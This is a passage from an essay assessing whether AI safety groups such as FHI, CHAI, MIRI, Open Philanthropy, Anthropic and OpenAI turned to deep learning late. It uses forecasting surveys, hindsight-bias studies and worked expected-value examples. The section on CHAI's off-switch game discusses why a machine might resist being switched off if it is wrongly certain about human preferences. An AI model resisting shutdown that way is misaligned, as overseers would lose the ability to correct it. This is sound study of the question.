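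Sandberg makes a stronger claim for *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report by his colleague Eric Drexler, writing that it appeared just before the revolution in large language models and prefigured much of what followed. Drexler argued that people often have little need for an AI that pursues its own goals, and that companies would more naturally build many separate AI services. The timing helps Sandberg's case, since GPT-2 came out the same year. But Drexler's argument was about how companies would organise and sell AI, and he could have been right whatever method they used to build it.

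FHI has a good excuse for the years after GPT-3, when it could hardly have built a new team to study language models. From 2020, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring or raising money, and FHI never spent a large part of the £13.3 million that Open Philanthropy had granted it in 2018. The excuse does not cover the years just before the pandemic, when FHI had about 40 staff and plenty of money.

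### CHAI's different foundation

CHAI's progress reports are not retrospectives in the same sense. The most useful, *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020), covers CHAI's first four years and is dated 30 September 2020. Russell and his staff wrote it four months after OpenAI published GPT-3 and more than two years before ChatGPT, so it shows fairly well what CHAI thought important at the time.

Russell mainly objected to what he calls the "standard model" of AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective to pursue. CHAI wanted to replace this with machines that aim to satisfy human preferences, are uncertain what those preferences are, and treat human behaviour as evidence about them. Its researchers studied this mathematically as an "assistance game" between a person and a machine.

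One of these games shows why such a machine might let people switch it off. Suppose the machine estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Carrying out the plan is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine waits, and the user stops the plan exactly when it would do harm, the average rises to 6. In general, if U is the plan's uncertain value, waiting is worth the expected value of max(U, 0), which is never less than the value of either alternative. The benefit disappears once the machine is certain about U. Russell conceded that a machine could still resist if it was wrongly certain about human preferences.

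The argument does not depend on neural networks, and Russell presented this as an advantage. He wrote that the new model was strictly more general than the standard one and that developers could implement it in many ways. But the argument specifies what a machine should believe, and someone who trains a network by gradient descent can't simply write that belief into it. Russell planned to reduce this gap by studying how to train systems when the training objective is itself uncertain. He described CHAI as only in the first phase of making the model practical.

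CHAI also worked directly on neural networks. Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked game-playing agents trained by deep reinforcement learning and found serious failures in agents that had looked robust in other tests. Another project tried to divide deep networks into modules that people could understand more easily. Russell listed both under "Other research outputs". This suggests that CHAI had the skills to make deep learning its main subject but had other priorities.

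In 2020 Russell saw a "gaping hole" in AI research because no good theory explained why a machine should know things, reason and plan when it could just learn how to act from its past inputs, as some neural networks do. He hoped better mathematics would help people design safe systems out of clear and distinct parts, and he planned to work on embedded agency, ideally with MIRI. In public remarks since then, he has mostly criticised large language models as systems whose workings and goals nobody understands, which is consistent with what he wanted in 2020.

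This resembles MIRI's deliberate delay, though CHAI published most of its work at the leading machine-learning conferences and hoped to persuade that community to change its methods. CHAI seems to have published no admission that it was late. It could even claim some foresight, because it had been studying how to learn people's preferences since 2016, before companies trained chatbots with human feedback. But that training usually optimises the network for a single learned score, which is close to the fixed objective that Russell argued against. His 2020 list of products that might demonstrate the new model included recommendation systems, digital assistants, household robots and financial advisers, but no general-purpose language model.

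### 80,000 Hours and its list of mistakes

80,000 Hours keeps an official public record of what it regrets, *Our mistakes*, drawn from its regular reviews. The organisation wrote most entries within a year or two of the events, which leaves less room for hindsight bias than in FHI's report, which covers almost two decades.

None of 80,000 Hours' entries since 2017 is about being late to deep learning. The closest, from 2018, shows that the organisation was already sending people into machine learning. 80,000 Hours regretted not having worked out how good at computer science someone needed to be to do useful safety research. Early that year, some leading people in the field had said that candidates should be able to get into one of the world's top three or so machine learning PhD programmes. 80,000 Hours set the bar at the top ten in its published advice but remained unsure. Some people it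 had advised in 2017 were still following its older recommendations.

Most of those people were doing graduate work in machine learning, which 80,000 Hours thought would also prepare them for careers in AI policy or engineering. So it was steering some of its readers toward the subject in the same year that MIRI wound down its machine-learning agenda. 80,000 Hours thought it had been wrong to encourage some people who might not be strong enough, but it did not regret the choice of subject.

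80,000 Hours' other entry about AI changed direction over time. In its November 2020 review, the organisation regretted having seemed far too focused on AI between about 2017 and 2019. It had asked several engaged readers what they thought its views were and compared their answers with its staff's. The readers thought it valued AI careers, relative to other work for the long-term future, two to five times more highly than it did. To correct the impression, it published broader lists of problems and careers, and a podcast episode in which Ben Garfinkel, an FHI researcher, raised doubts about the movement's focus on AI.

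By July 2022, 80,000 Hours had added a note that its recent content seemed more likely to have *understated* how important it thought AI was. This note, which came four months before ChatGPT, is the closest 80,000 Hours comes to admitting a delay. It had toned down its emphasis on AI in 2020, the year GPT-3 appeared, which was unlucky timing. But that correction was meant to describe the staff's views accurately, and the staff considered AI safety the top priority throughout. 80,000 Hours also worried at the time that readers would overcorrect, so it chose milder steps. We would call this a failure of communication, which is little evidence about whether the staff foresaw what neural networks could do.

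Elsewhere on the page, 80,000 Hours separates bad outcomes from bad decisions. It said that removing a newsletter sign-up from its home page without enough analysis was a mistake given what it knew at the time. It thought its decision to keep using a company that later leaked some of its users' data had been reasonable by the same standard. It did not apply this test to its advice about AI.

80,000 Hours' advice may also have mattered less than the organisation once believed. In 2019 Cotra interviewed some of the people whose career changes it had counted among its greatest successes. Several gave it much less credit than it had given itself, and she estimated that its effect on the career changes it tracked was half what its 2018 evaluation had claimed. Earlier or better advice about machine learning would therefore probably have led fewer people to change careers than its own figures suggested.

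### The Center on Long-Term Risk and Google DeepMind

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies how advanced AI might cause suffering on a vast scale, does not seem to have published any account of whether it turned to deep learning at the right time. Its annual reviews mostly cover research, grants, hiring and plans. Deep learning was one of several topics in the research agenda on conflict between AI systems that Jesse Clifton wrote for CLR in 2019. One section covered the AI architectures of the day, including how several learning agents behave when trained together. The rest covered subjects such as bargaining, government policy and the theory of rational choice.

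Google DeepMind's safety team also seems to have published no retrospective on this question. Its public summaries, such as the one Rohin Shah and two colleagues wrote in August 2024, mainly describe recent projects and current priorities. The team can claim to have moved early, because it helped produce the 2017 experiments on learning from human preferences. But Ngo recalls that DeepMind paid little attention to the first GPT models, which suggests that its early start with game-playing networks did not lead quickly to work on language models. The team has neither confirmed nor disputed this in its summaries.

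### Anthropic's claim to have seen scaling early

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* contains the strongest claim of foresight that any of these groups has made. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, and it published the statement in March 2023, about three months after ChatGPT came out. According to the statement, some of the company's people noticed in the mid-2010s that larger AI systems were consistently more capable, and they suspected that the total computation used in training might be the most important factor. They plotted the computation used for the largest models and found that it was growing tenfold a year. At that rate it doubles in under four months, compared with about two years for Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips.

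In 2019 several of the future founders made the idea precise by developing "scaling laws", formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and to the data and computation used to train it. Partly because of these results, they led OpenAI's work on GPT-3.

The public record supports the claim about scaling laws well. Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, published the main results in a paper with colleagues in January 2020, four months before GPT-3. Jason Wei, who has worked on language models at Google and OpenAI, quotes the paper's central finding in his teaching slides, that performance "improves smoothly" as model size, data and computation increase. Under the paper's formula, the loss in predicting the next word is roughly proportional to the computation raised to the power −0.05. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, provided the model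 and the data grow to match. The formula gave reason to expect a model much larger than GPT-2 to predict text better.

The predictable fall in loss gave much less guidance about what else the model would be able to do. Wei asks why the success of language models was so surprising if scaling was so predictable. Part of the answer must be that a small, steady fall in loss can accompany a large change in a skill such as arithmetic or translation. Anthropic acknowledges this, writing that large models differ in kind from small ones and can change in sudden and unpredictable ways. Its founders had good grounds for expecting progress, but they could not have predicted GPT-3's abilities from the loss curve.

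The claim about the mid-2010s is harder to check. Anthropic did not exist then, so its account relies on what some of its founders remember. Ngo's recollection of an unpublished document that Amodei wrote around 2018 is consistent with the claim. The safety papers that Amodei helped write in those years fit it less well, since they dealt mainly with robots and game players. A researcher could notice that bigger networks did better without guessing that the ones trained on text would matter most, and the founders' published safety research does not show that they had guessed this.

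In 2019 Anthropic's founders thought any of several "walls" might stop progress in AI, including logical reasoning, long-term memory and the ability to handle images as well as text. AI had overcome some of these by 2023. The company acknowledged that its whole picture of rapid progress might be wrong and that its work on AI might have biased it, but not that it, or its founders while at OpenAI, had been slow in any respect.

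Anthropic did defend its earlier choice to train models with human feedback. Safety researchers have long argued about whether this counted as safety research, since it also made the models more valuable as products. Anthropic answered that it did, because the company's later methods built on this training and because it made AI more honest and easier to correct. Anthropic was responding to the charge that it had helped the industry along, rather than the charge that it had turned to deep learning late.

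### OpenAI's changing expectations

OpenAI's leaders also claim to have understood deep learning early. Sam Altman told the podcast 20VC that two things had seemed important when he helped start the company: deep learning seemed to be working, and it got better with scale. This is a founder's recollection, not an institutional statement. The first claim is easy to believe, because Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet, co-founded OpenAI and led its research. Confirming the second would require a document from 2015 or 2016. By February 2019 at the latest, OpenAI was writing publicly that it expected larger language models to improve.

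OpenAI's official statements are more modest. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, and gave this as a reason to release systems gradually and learn from their use. It also wrote that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. This amounts to a defence of doing safety research inside a company that builds large neural networks, though OpenAI did not say when it reached this view.

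In March 2025, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to see AGI as a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Under the old view, it explained, the only way to prepare was to treat existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It gave withholding GPT-2 in 2019 as an example.

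OpenAI was describing a time when it was already building large language models and, by its later standards, took precautions against them too early. This is nearly the opposite of admitting that it turned to deep learning late.

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and worked on the GPT-2 release, disputed the account within days. Fortune reported the dispute in *OpenAI ex policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety history* (2025). Brundage argued that the release was an early case of the gradual approach OpenAI now recommends and did not depend on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. OpenAI released a partial version of GPT-2 in 2019 and the full model months later, which supports the first part of his argument.

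Some of OpenAI's leaders may well have expected AGI to arrive suddenly, but that probably doesn't explain why the company held back GPT-2. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had done so because of "concerns about malicious applications", and a company can worry that people will misuse a text generator without having any view about how AGI will arrive. Not all of its safety researchers expected a sudden change, either. Paul Christiano, who was working there at the time, argued publicly in February 2018 that AI would probably transform the economy gradually.

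Fortune also read OpenAI as conceding that its fears of misuse had been overblown. OpenAI's text does not quite say this, though its phrase "outsized caution" suggests it. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the lesson, arguing that when a technology is improving exponentially, people who refuse to act until they can see its effects will always act too late. He thought it would be dangerous to conclude that OpenAI had looked silly over GPT-2 without understanding exactly why the decision was a mistake. This seems right to us, since a precaution can turn out to be unnecessary and still have been sensible when it was taken.

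### Admitting delay and claiming foresight

| Group | When it wrote | Kind of statement | What it conceded | What it defended or claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | April 2024 | Final report, mostly one researcher's view | Poor university politics, communication and internal structure | Early attention to AI |
| CHAI | September 2020 | Institutional report from the period | Its model was not yet practical | A new foundation for AI |
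| 80,000 Hours | 2018 to 2022 | Institutional list of mistakes | Unclear advice on machine learning; too much, then perhaps too little, emphasis on AI | AI safety as its top priority |
| CLR | No known retrospective | | | |
| Google DeepMind safety team | No known retrospective | | | |
| Anthropic | March 2023 | Institutional, with founders' memories | Possible bias; uncertainty in 2019 | Early recognition of scaling |
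| OpenAI | February 2023 and March 2025 | Institutional | It had expected AGI to arrive suddenly | Gradual release; safety work on its most capable models |

Only MIRI, Open Philanthropy and, in a small way, 80,000 Hours admit some delay. MIRI admits that a forecast failed, Open Philanthropy admits that it spent slowly, and 80,000 Hours faults how it presented its views. None of them has said that it should have made neural networks its main subject sooner.

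FHI and Anthropic claim foresight, as Altman does for OpenAI, but each claim is about something different. Sandberg says FHI saw AI's importance early, and Anthropic says its founders saw how much networks would improve as they got larger. Anthropic's claim is far more specific, and the scaling paper of January 2020 supports it better than any document supports the others. Neither FHI's claim nor Anthropic's establishes that the people who made it chose the right safety research at the time. Anthropic's founders come closest, because they were at least experimenting on neural networks by 2017.

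## Were the choices reasonable on what was known at the time?

Several of these groups say their early choices made sense given what they knew. Karnofsky judged his own slow change of mind about AI risk by this standard, and Berger and Oehlsen defended Open Philanthropy's cautious start similarly. The standard is fair, but it is hard to apply in 2026, when readers already know that neural networks worked.

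### How knowing the outcome distorts judgment

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments that measured the problem. In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then gave a probability for each of four possible endings. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four groups also read a sentence presenting a different ending as the true one.

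Students who had not been told the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, reading about an outcome made it seem more likely. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds.

The other two experiments are closer to the position of someone judging MIRI or Open Philanthropy. In both, students had to ignore an ending they knew, and trying to do so hardly helped. When Fischhoff asked 80 students who had read an ending to answer as they would have without knowing it, they still put its probability 9.2 points too high. In the last experiment, students guessed how others who did not know the ending had answered, and overshot by 8.7 points.

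Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. According to one sentence in the passage, British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who thought the British had won rated this sentence much more relevant than did students who thought the Gurkas had won. In the same way, a reader today will naturally notice researchers who backed neural networks in 2015 and overlook equally able people who backed something else.

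Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated studies, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failures. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings, including medical diagnosis and legal judgments. Warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct how things looked beforehand might reduce it. Forecasts written down at the time are therefore more useful than resolving to be fair.

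Someone who correctly estimates what the probabilities were at the time of a decision may still judge it by its result, which is called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but had an 8% risk of killing him. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the students knew the risk in both cases. Seven of the eight students questioned afterwards said outcomes should not count, but as a group those seven also showed the bias.

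*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The physician's rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a wider gap than in the original study.

Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is especially relevant to groups that left neural networks alone. A man could choose $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choosing the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and at 9.3 if it would have won. People therefore rate a decision lower when the rejected option turns out well. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, describe outcome bias and hindsight bias as independent effects, so correcting for one may leave the other in place.

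Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision when the judge lacks information that the decision-maker had. This applies to MIRI's private research and to the committee that set Open Philanthropy's later grants to MIRI, since outsiders know little about the information MIRI or the committee had. It applies much less where people published their reasoning.

### Forecasts from before the outcome

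Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey from 2012 and 2013, shortly after AlexNet. They asked which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and respondents could choose as many as they liked. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%, and neural networks came fourth with 39.6%. About a third (32.5%) chose methods that nobody yet knew, and 21.3% chose systems based on logic.

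Only 170 of about 550 people answered the survey, and two-thirds of those who did had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. The two researchers also attached little importance to the exact list of approaches. Despite these weaknesses, the results make it hard to argue that informed people in 2013 generally expected neural networks to lead to human-level AI. A theorist who declined to bet on any method in 2014 was well within the range of expert opinion.

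*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of people closer to the technology. In May and June 2016, just after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, 352 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences gave forecasts. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within nine years, and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by about 2061. Others in the sample forecast when machines could take over every occupation, which is logically much the same question, and their 50% date was 122 years away. A gap that size suggests most respondents did not have a settled view.

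Some of their more specific forecasts gave dates that were too late. They expected a machine to write a good high-school history essay in about ten years and simple Python programs in about eight. Language models could do both tasks years earlier than forecast.

Forecasts changed surprisingly little in later surveys. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reported a survey of people at three conferences in 2018, in which the median forecast was a 50% chance that AI would be able to automate 90% of human tasks within 25 years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reported a survey from late 2019, several months after GPT-2. Machine-learning researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060, almost the same date as in 2016, though they expected several nearer milestones sooner than before.

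Some safety researchers expected AI much sooner. In 2017 Toby Ord asked eight FHI staff, including himself but not Bostrom, to draw curves showing how likely AGI was by each year, without seeing one another's. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, with a middle value of 2034. According to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, "short" timelines meant roughly 10 to 20 years before ChatGPT came out. By that standard, most of the eight had short timelines.

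Ord published these dates only in 2025. He appears to have kept the original curves, which makes them much better evidence than a memory, but nobody outside FHI could use or check them before then. One commenter in the dispute that Yudkowsky started wished that people would publish hashes of beliefs they have to keep private. A hash is a short code computed from a document. It reveals nothing about the contents but lets the writer prove later that the document has not changed.

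The FHI dates are evidence of good judgment about timing, but they also make it harder for FHI to defend its choices by citing the surveys. A group that expects AGI in 17 years has more reason than one expecting it in 45 to think it will come from methods already in use, yet FHI as a whole still did not make neural networks its main subject.

| Who gave the forecast | Year | Level of AI | 50% or median date |
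|---|---|---|---|
| Four groups of experts (Müller and Bostrom) | 2012–13 | Does most human jobs as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Machine-learning researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2016 | Does every task better and more cheaply than people | About 2061 |
| Eight FHI staff | 2017 | AGI | 2034 |
| Conference attendees (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | 2018 | Can automate 90% of human tasks | About 2043 |
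| Machine-learning researchers (Horowitz) | 2019 | Does all or almost all human tasks | 2060 |

The definitions differ, so a gap of a few years between rows means little. The dates also don't show which method people expected to work. Someone could expect AGI in 2034 from a new idea, or in 2061 from very large neural networks.

A 2022 forecasting tournament shows how easy it was to underestimate neural networks even after GPT-3. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, and they finished a month before ChatGPT appeared. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares some of their answers with the numbers in Cotra's forecasting model. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive AI experiment to use $35 million of computing by the end of 2024, while Cotra had assumed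 $1 billion by 2025.

The research group Epoch later estimated that GPT-4 had cost about $50 million to train in 2022, so the superforecasters' figure for 2024 was probably too low by the time the tournament ended. Hadshar found in 2023 that Cotra's figure was still far above any known training run, and Cotra had become less confident of it. But the superforecasters were further off about the trend, expecting spending to double only every 8.4 years and to reach about $300 million in 2050. Some argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million and that recent growth could not last. Replacing Cotra's numbers with the superforecasters' moves her model's median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090.

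The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* confirms that participants underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters most of all. Language models scored much higher than participants had expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

This record partly supports the safety groups' defence. If forecasters with excellent track records could be so wrong in 2022, an organisation that underrated neural networks in 2015 was not unusually foolish. But the superforecasters were generalists, and most of the conference authors were paid to do research rather than to think about where it was leading. MIRI, FHI and Open Philanthropy all asked to be taken seriously because they had thought harder than other people about advanced AI, so matching the average is a rather low standard for them. In 2016, 63% of the machine-learning researchers thought work on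 the risks of highly advanced AI was less valuable than work on other problems in their field, and no safety group would accept that answer as a guide to what was reasonable.

In the same dispute, a former CHAI researcher defended Open Philanthropy by arguing that from 2016 to 2020 almost everyone thought AGI was a long way off and there were few good arguments about its timing. Open Philanthropy nevertheless concluded that there was a real chance of AGI within two decades, and it put considerable effort into preparing for that. We think this is a good defence of its forecast, but it is less helpful for deciding whether Open Philanthropy chose the right kind of research.

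### The people who expected scaling to work

A few people argued early on that neural networks would keep improving with more computing power. Ngo recalls in *What just happened?* that Amodei called this the "big blob of compute" hypothesis in an unpublished document from about 2018. He also recalls that Jan Leike used similar reasoning in a 2019 talk to DeepMind's safety team to argue for timelines of about six years, presumably to AGI. Ngo thinks almost nobody else at DeepMind was sympathetic except Shane Legg, one of its founders.

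Two public essays made similar arguments. In "The Bitter Lesson" (March 2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that take advantage of more computation had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. In "The Scaling Hypothesis", the independent writer Gwern Branwen made the case for neural networks in particular, but only after GPT-3 came out in May 2020.

These dates matter for the defence because someone choosing a research programme in 2014 or 2015 could not have read any of the four. By the end of 2016 they could have read Christiano's case for preparing for prosaic AGI and Karnofsky's for taking deep learning seriously, but both men treated it only as a possibility worth preparing for. In 2018 OpenAI published figures suggesting that the computing used in the largest training runs was doubling about every three and a half months. The figures were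 public evidence that developers were testing the idea, though they could not show whether it was right.

Some groups had better access than the public. Open Philanthropy had the best, since Amodei was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky in 2017. Whether Karnofsky read the 2018 document is unknown, but he almost certainly knew its main idea. DeepMind's safety team heard Leike's argument in person. The safety researchers MacAskill remembers arguing for five-year timelines in 2017 were also promoting a view of AI that put scaling first. Ord ran his exercise at FHI the same year.

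The evidence about MIRI is thinner. Ngo mentions a 2014 discussion between Amodei and Yudkowsky, but that was about four years before Amodei's document, so it shows little more than that the two men were in contact. But MIRI's staff knew Christiano's views well, and by April 2017 MIRI had itself concluded that AGI might need fewer new ideas than it had previously thought. CHAI and 80,000 Hours have published nothing that shows what they had heard.

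Knowing the argument for scaling did not oblige anyone to accept it. Its early advocates were right about the method, but some expected faster progress than occurred. MacAskill now calls the 2017 researchers remarkably insightful in general but clearly too aggressive in their numbers. Someone who checked those forecasts in mid-2022 would have found no AGI and might reasonably have trusted the forecasters less.

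The record is also selective, because confident theories about AI were common in 2015 and people now repeat the ones that came true. To know how far a sensible listener should have trusted Amodei, we would need a list of everyone who argued as confidently for another approach, and nobody kept one. The survey of 2012 and 2013 at least suggests that other approaches had plenty of supporters.

Two participants in the 2025 dispute disagreed about how much weight to give a weak argument when no better one is available. They were discussing biological anchors, but the question applies equally to scaling. One argued that a speculative argument adds one unlikely hypothesis to many others nobody has thought of, so it should hardly change anyone's overall view. The other, the former CHAI researcher, replied that doing nothing is also a choice, and that people who start with almost no information can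 reasonably change their views a lot on weak evidence if it has some connection to reality.

We find the second view more persuasive for a funder, which has to spend its money on something. It is less decisive for a small research group whose staff are already trained in one kind of work. Even a funder, though, needed more information than a strong hint that neural networks would work.

### A worked example

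A simple calculation can separate a forecast about deep learning from a decision about what to work on. The numbers are purely illustrative. Imagine a group in 2015 that can put its next year of effort into theory, such as agent foundations, or into early safety work on neural networks. Let

- p be the probability that deep learning leads to AGI;
- T be the value of the theory if AGI comes from some other method;
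- t be the share of that value that survives if AGI comes from deep learning;
- M be the value of the neural-network work if deep learning leads to AGI and the methods stay the same;
- d be the share of M that survives later changes in method, such as the move from game-playing networks to language models.

The example also assumes that the neural-network work is worth nothing if deep learning does not lead to AGI.

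The expected value of theory is (1 − p)T + ptT, and the expected value of neural-network work is pdM. The neural-network work is better when

pdM > (1 − p)T + ptT.

Moving every term with p to the left gives p(dM + (1 − t)T) > T, and therefore

p > T / (dM + (1 − t)T).

Suppose the two kinds of work are equally valuable in the conditions that suit them (T = M = 1). If a fifth of the theory survives in a world of deep learning (t = 0.2) and half of the neural-network work survives changes in method (d = 0.5), the threshold is 1/1.3, so a group would have had to be about 77% confident in deep learning before it switched. If all the neural-network work survives, the threshold falls to 1/1.8, or about 56%.

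| T | M | t | d | Neural-network work is better if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No value of p |
| 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | No value of p |

On the first two rows, theory was a reasonable choice in 2015 for anyone who thought deep learning had less than an even chance, which probably included most experts. Hindsight bias could change this verdict. Suppose a critic today thinks a sensible person in 2015 would have put p at 60%. If knowing the outcome has doubled the critic's odds, roughly as it did for Fischhoff's students, the corrected figure is about 43%, which is below both thresholds. A result about the Gurka war can't provide an exact correction for AI, but an error of that size would be enough to make a defensible choice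 look like a blunder.

The answer depends most on the relative values of T and M, because they can differ by much more than the other terms. In 2016, Christiano thought that a chance of just over 10% was enough to make prosaic AGI the main focus of alignment research. If t is 0.2, a 10% threshold requires dM to be about nine times T. His argument about urgency might justify that ratio.

MIRI thought M was small because it doubted that anyone could make such systems safe in time. In the last row, where M is 0.3, theory is better even if deep learning is certain to lead to AGI. So MIRI could have been badly wrong about p and still have made the right choice given its own values of M and T. Bensinger's defence of MIRI depends on this point. To show that the decision itself was unreasonable, a critic has to show that MIRI should have expected more from safety work on neural networks.

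The share of theory that survives, t, is also in dispute. Garrabrant's claim that agent foundations was about agents of every kind implies a high t, while Dewey doubted that such a general theory would help engineers with any particular system. In this example, neural-network work can be the better choice only if dM is larger than tT. MIRI's 2017 search for an alternative to gradient descent had a low t, because its main product would lose most of its value if somebody else reached AGI through deep learning first. That makes the project harder to defend than agent foundations for anyone who thought deep learning had a good chance of leading to AGI.

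The example so far treats the choice as all or nothing, which is too crude for a funder or the field as a whole. Suppose each doubling of spending on either kind of work adds a fixed benefit proportional to that work's expected value. With p at 0.3 and the assumptions in the first row, theory has an expected value of 0.76 and neural-network work 0.15. The best split of the money then gives neural-network work 0.15/(0.15 + 0.76), or about 16%, even though p is far below the threshold of 0.77.

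This result reflects worse on the field than the threshold does. A small group can reasonably specialise if other people are covering the rest. But in 2015 hardly anyone worried about advanced AI was working on neural networks, and it is hard to find values that justify a share close to zero without accepting MIRI's pessimism about M. Open Philanthropy did not share that pessimism. By 2017 it was funding some research on neural networks, in line with the calculation, but its growing support for MIRI in 2019 and 2020 fits less well. Its own advisers had said that agent foundations would help least if deep learning led to transformative AI by about 2036, which amounts to saying that t was low.

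### How AlphaGo, GPT-2 and GPT-3 should have changed the estimate

A choice that was reasonable in 2015 can become unreasonable as evidence arrives. The usual way to update the probability that deep learning leads to AGI is to convert it to odds, then multiply the odds by how likely the new evidence was if deep learning leads to AGI, divided by how likely it was if deep learning does not.

AlphaGo's win was modest evidence that deep learning could lead to AGI. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play against itself without limit, so a method that would later stall well short of AGI might still have mastered it. Grace and colleagues noted that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, compared with perhaps 50,000 in Lee Sedol's career. The researchers they surveyed two months after the match thought it would be nearly 18 more years before a program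 could beat the best players with only as much practice as a human gets. AlphaGo should have counted for more with people whose theories had ruled it out. Yudkowsky had expected some other method to master Go, so he had particular reason to revise his view of neural networks.

GPT-2 was weaker at its tasks than AlphaGo was at Go, but it was better evidence about general ability, because it could attempt several tasks after training only on text prediction. It also suggested that learning from unlabelled data might not be the obstacle Karnofsky had feared in 2016. The 2019 survey suggests that most machine-learning researchers hardly changed their long-term forecasts in response.

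GPT-3 tested OpenAI's expectation that larger language models would keep improving, which Kaplan's formulas had made precise four months earlier. If scaling had been about to fail, a model over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 could well have shown it. Instead, GPT-3 learned new tasks from a few examples. This still left open whether the same method could reach AGI.

Suppose the ratios were 1.5 for AlphaGo, 2 for GPT-2 and 3 for GPT-3.

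| p in 2015 | After AlphaGo (2016) | After GPT-2 (2019) | After GPT-3 (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 25% | 50% |
| 30% | 39% | 56% | 79% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% |

These ratios are guesses made with hindsight, so they are more likely to be too high than too low. They also count GPT-2 and GPT-3 as separate evidence, though GPT-3 was largely a bigger version of GPT-2. Even so, AlphaGo alone does not take anyone in the table past the 77% threshold. Someone who started at 30% or 50% passes it only with GPT-3. With the lower threshold of 56%, someone who started at 50% should have switched in 2016, and someone who started at 30% would have been on the borderline in early 2019.

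On these numbers, putting theory first was reasonable in 2015 and still defensible in 2017, when MIRI wound down its machine-learning agenda. After May 2020, most people who continued to prefer theory needed a reason other than doubt about deep learning. MIRI's reason was that it still expected safety work on neural networks to achieve very little.

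## Would an earlier turn have been better?

Anyone who calls a group late to deep learning assumes that the group would have done more good by turning to it sooner. In the worked example, whether that is true depended mostly on M, the value of safety work on neural networks. Christiano, who did some of the earliest such work, thinks it was valuable. MIRI thinks it could not have been enough, and Ngo now argues that much of it defeated its own purpose.

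### The case for starting sooner

The best argument for early experiments comes from Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, although he was defending his own past work, not accusing anyone of being late. He and his colleagues demonstrated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017. He argues that researchers can't get far with the harder problems of alignment until somebody has implemented the basic solutions. People who propose a fix for a speculative failure of RLHF will convince few others if nobody has built RLHF or seen it fail. Once researchers have built it, they can find out which of the predicted failures happen.

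He also thinks that a lot of older alignment research addressed problems RLHF already solves and missed the important ways RLHF fails. Much of that research was necessary only if RLHF needed an impractical amount of human judgment. Theorists could therefore have learned from an earlier experiment which problems to drop.

Christiano also argues that researchers learn how to turn ideas into working systems by doing it, and he expects this experience to help even with alignment methods quite unlike RLHF. He says Yudkowsky often dismisses plans as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano replies that engineers can build complicated things in small steps, and that some of the plans Yudkowsky rejects are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the human judges.

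Sam Marks leads a team at Anthropic that studies how people can supervise AI on tasks they can't easily judge. Replying to Ngo in the comments on *What just happened?*, he gave a scientific reason for trying simple methods first. If researchers train a system through debates that a person judges, and it does well, they can't tell whether the debates made any difference unless they have already tried training on human judgments alone.

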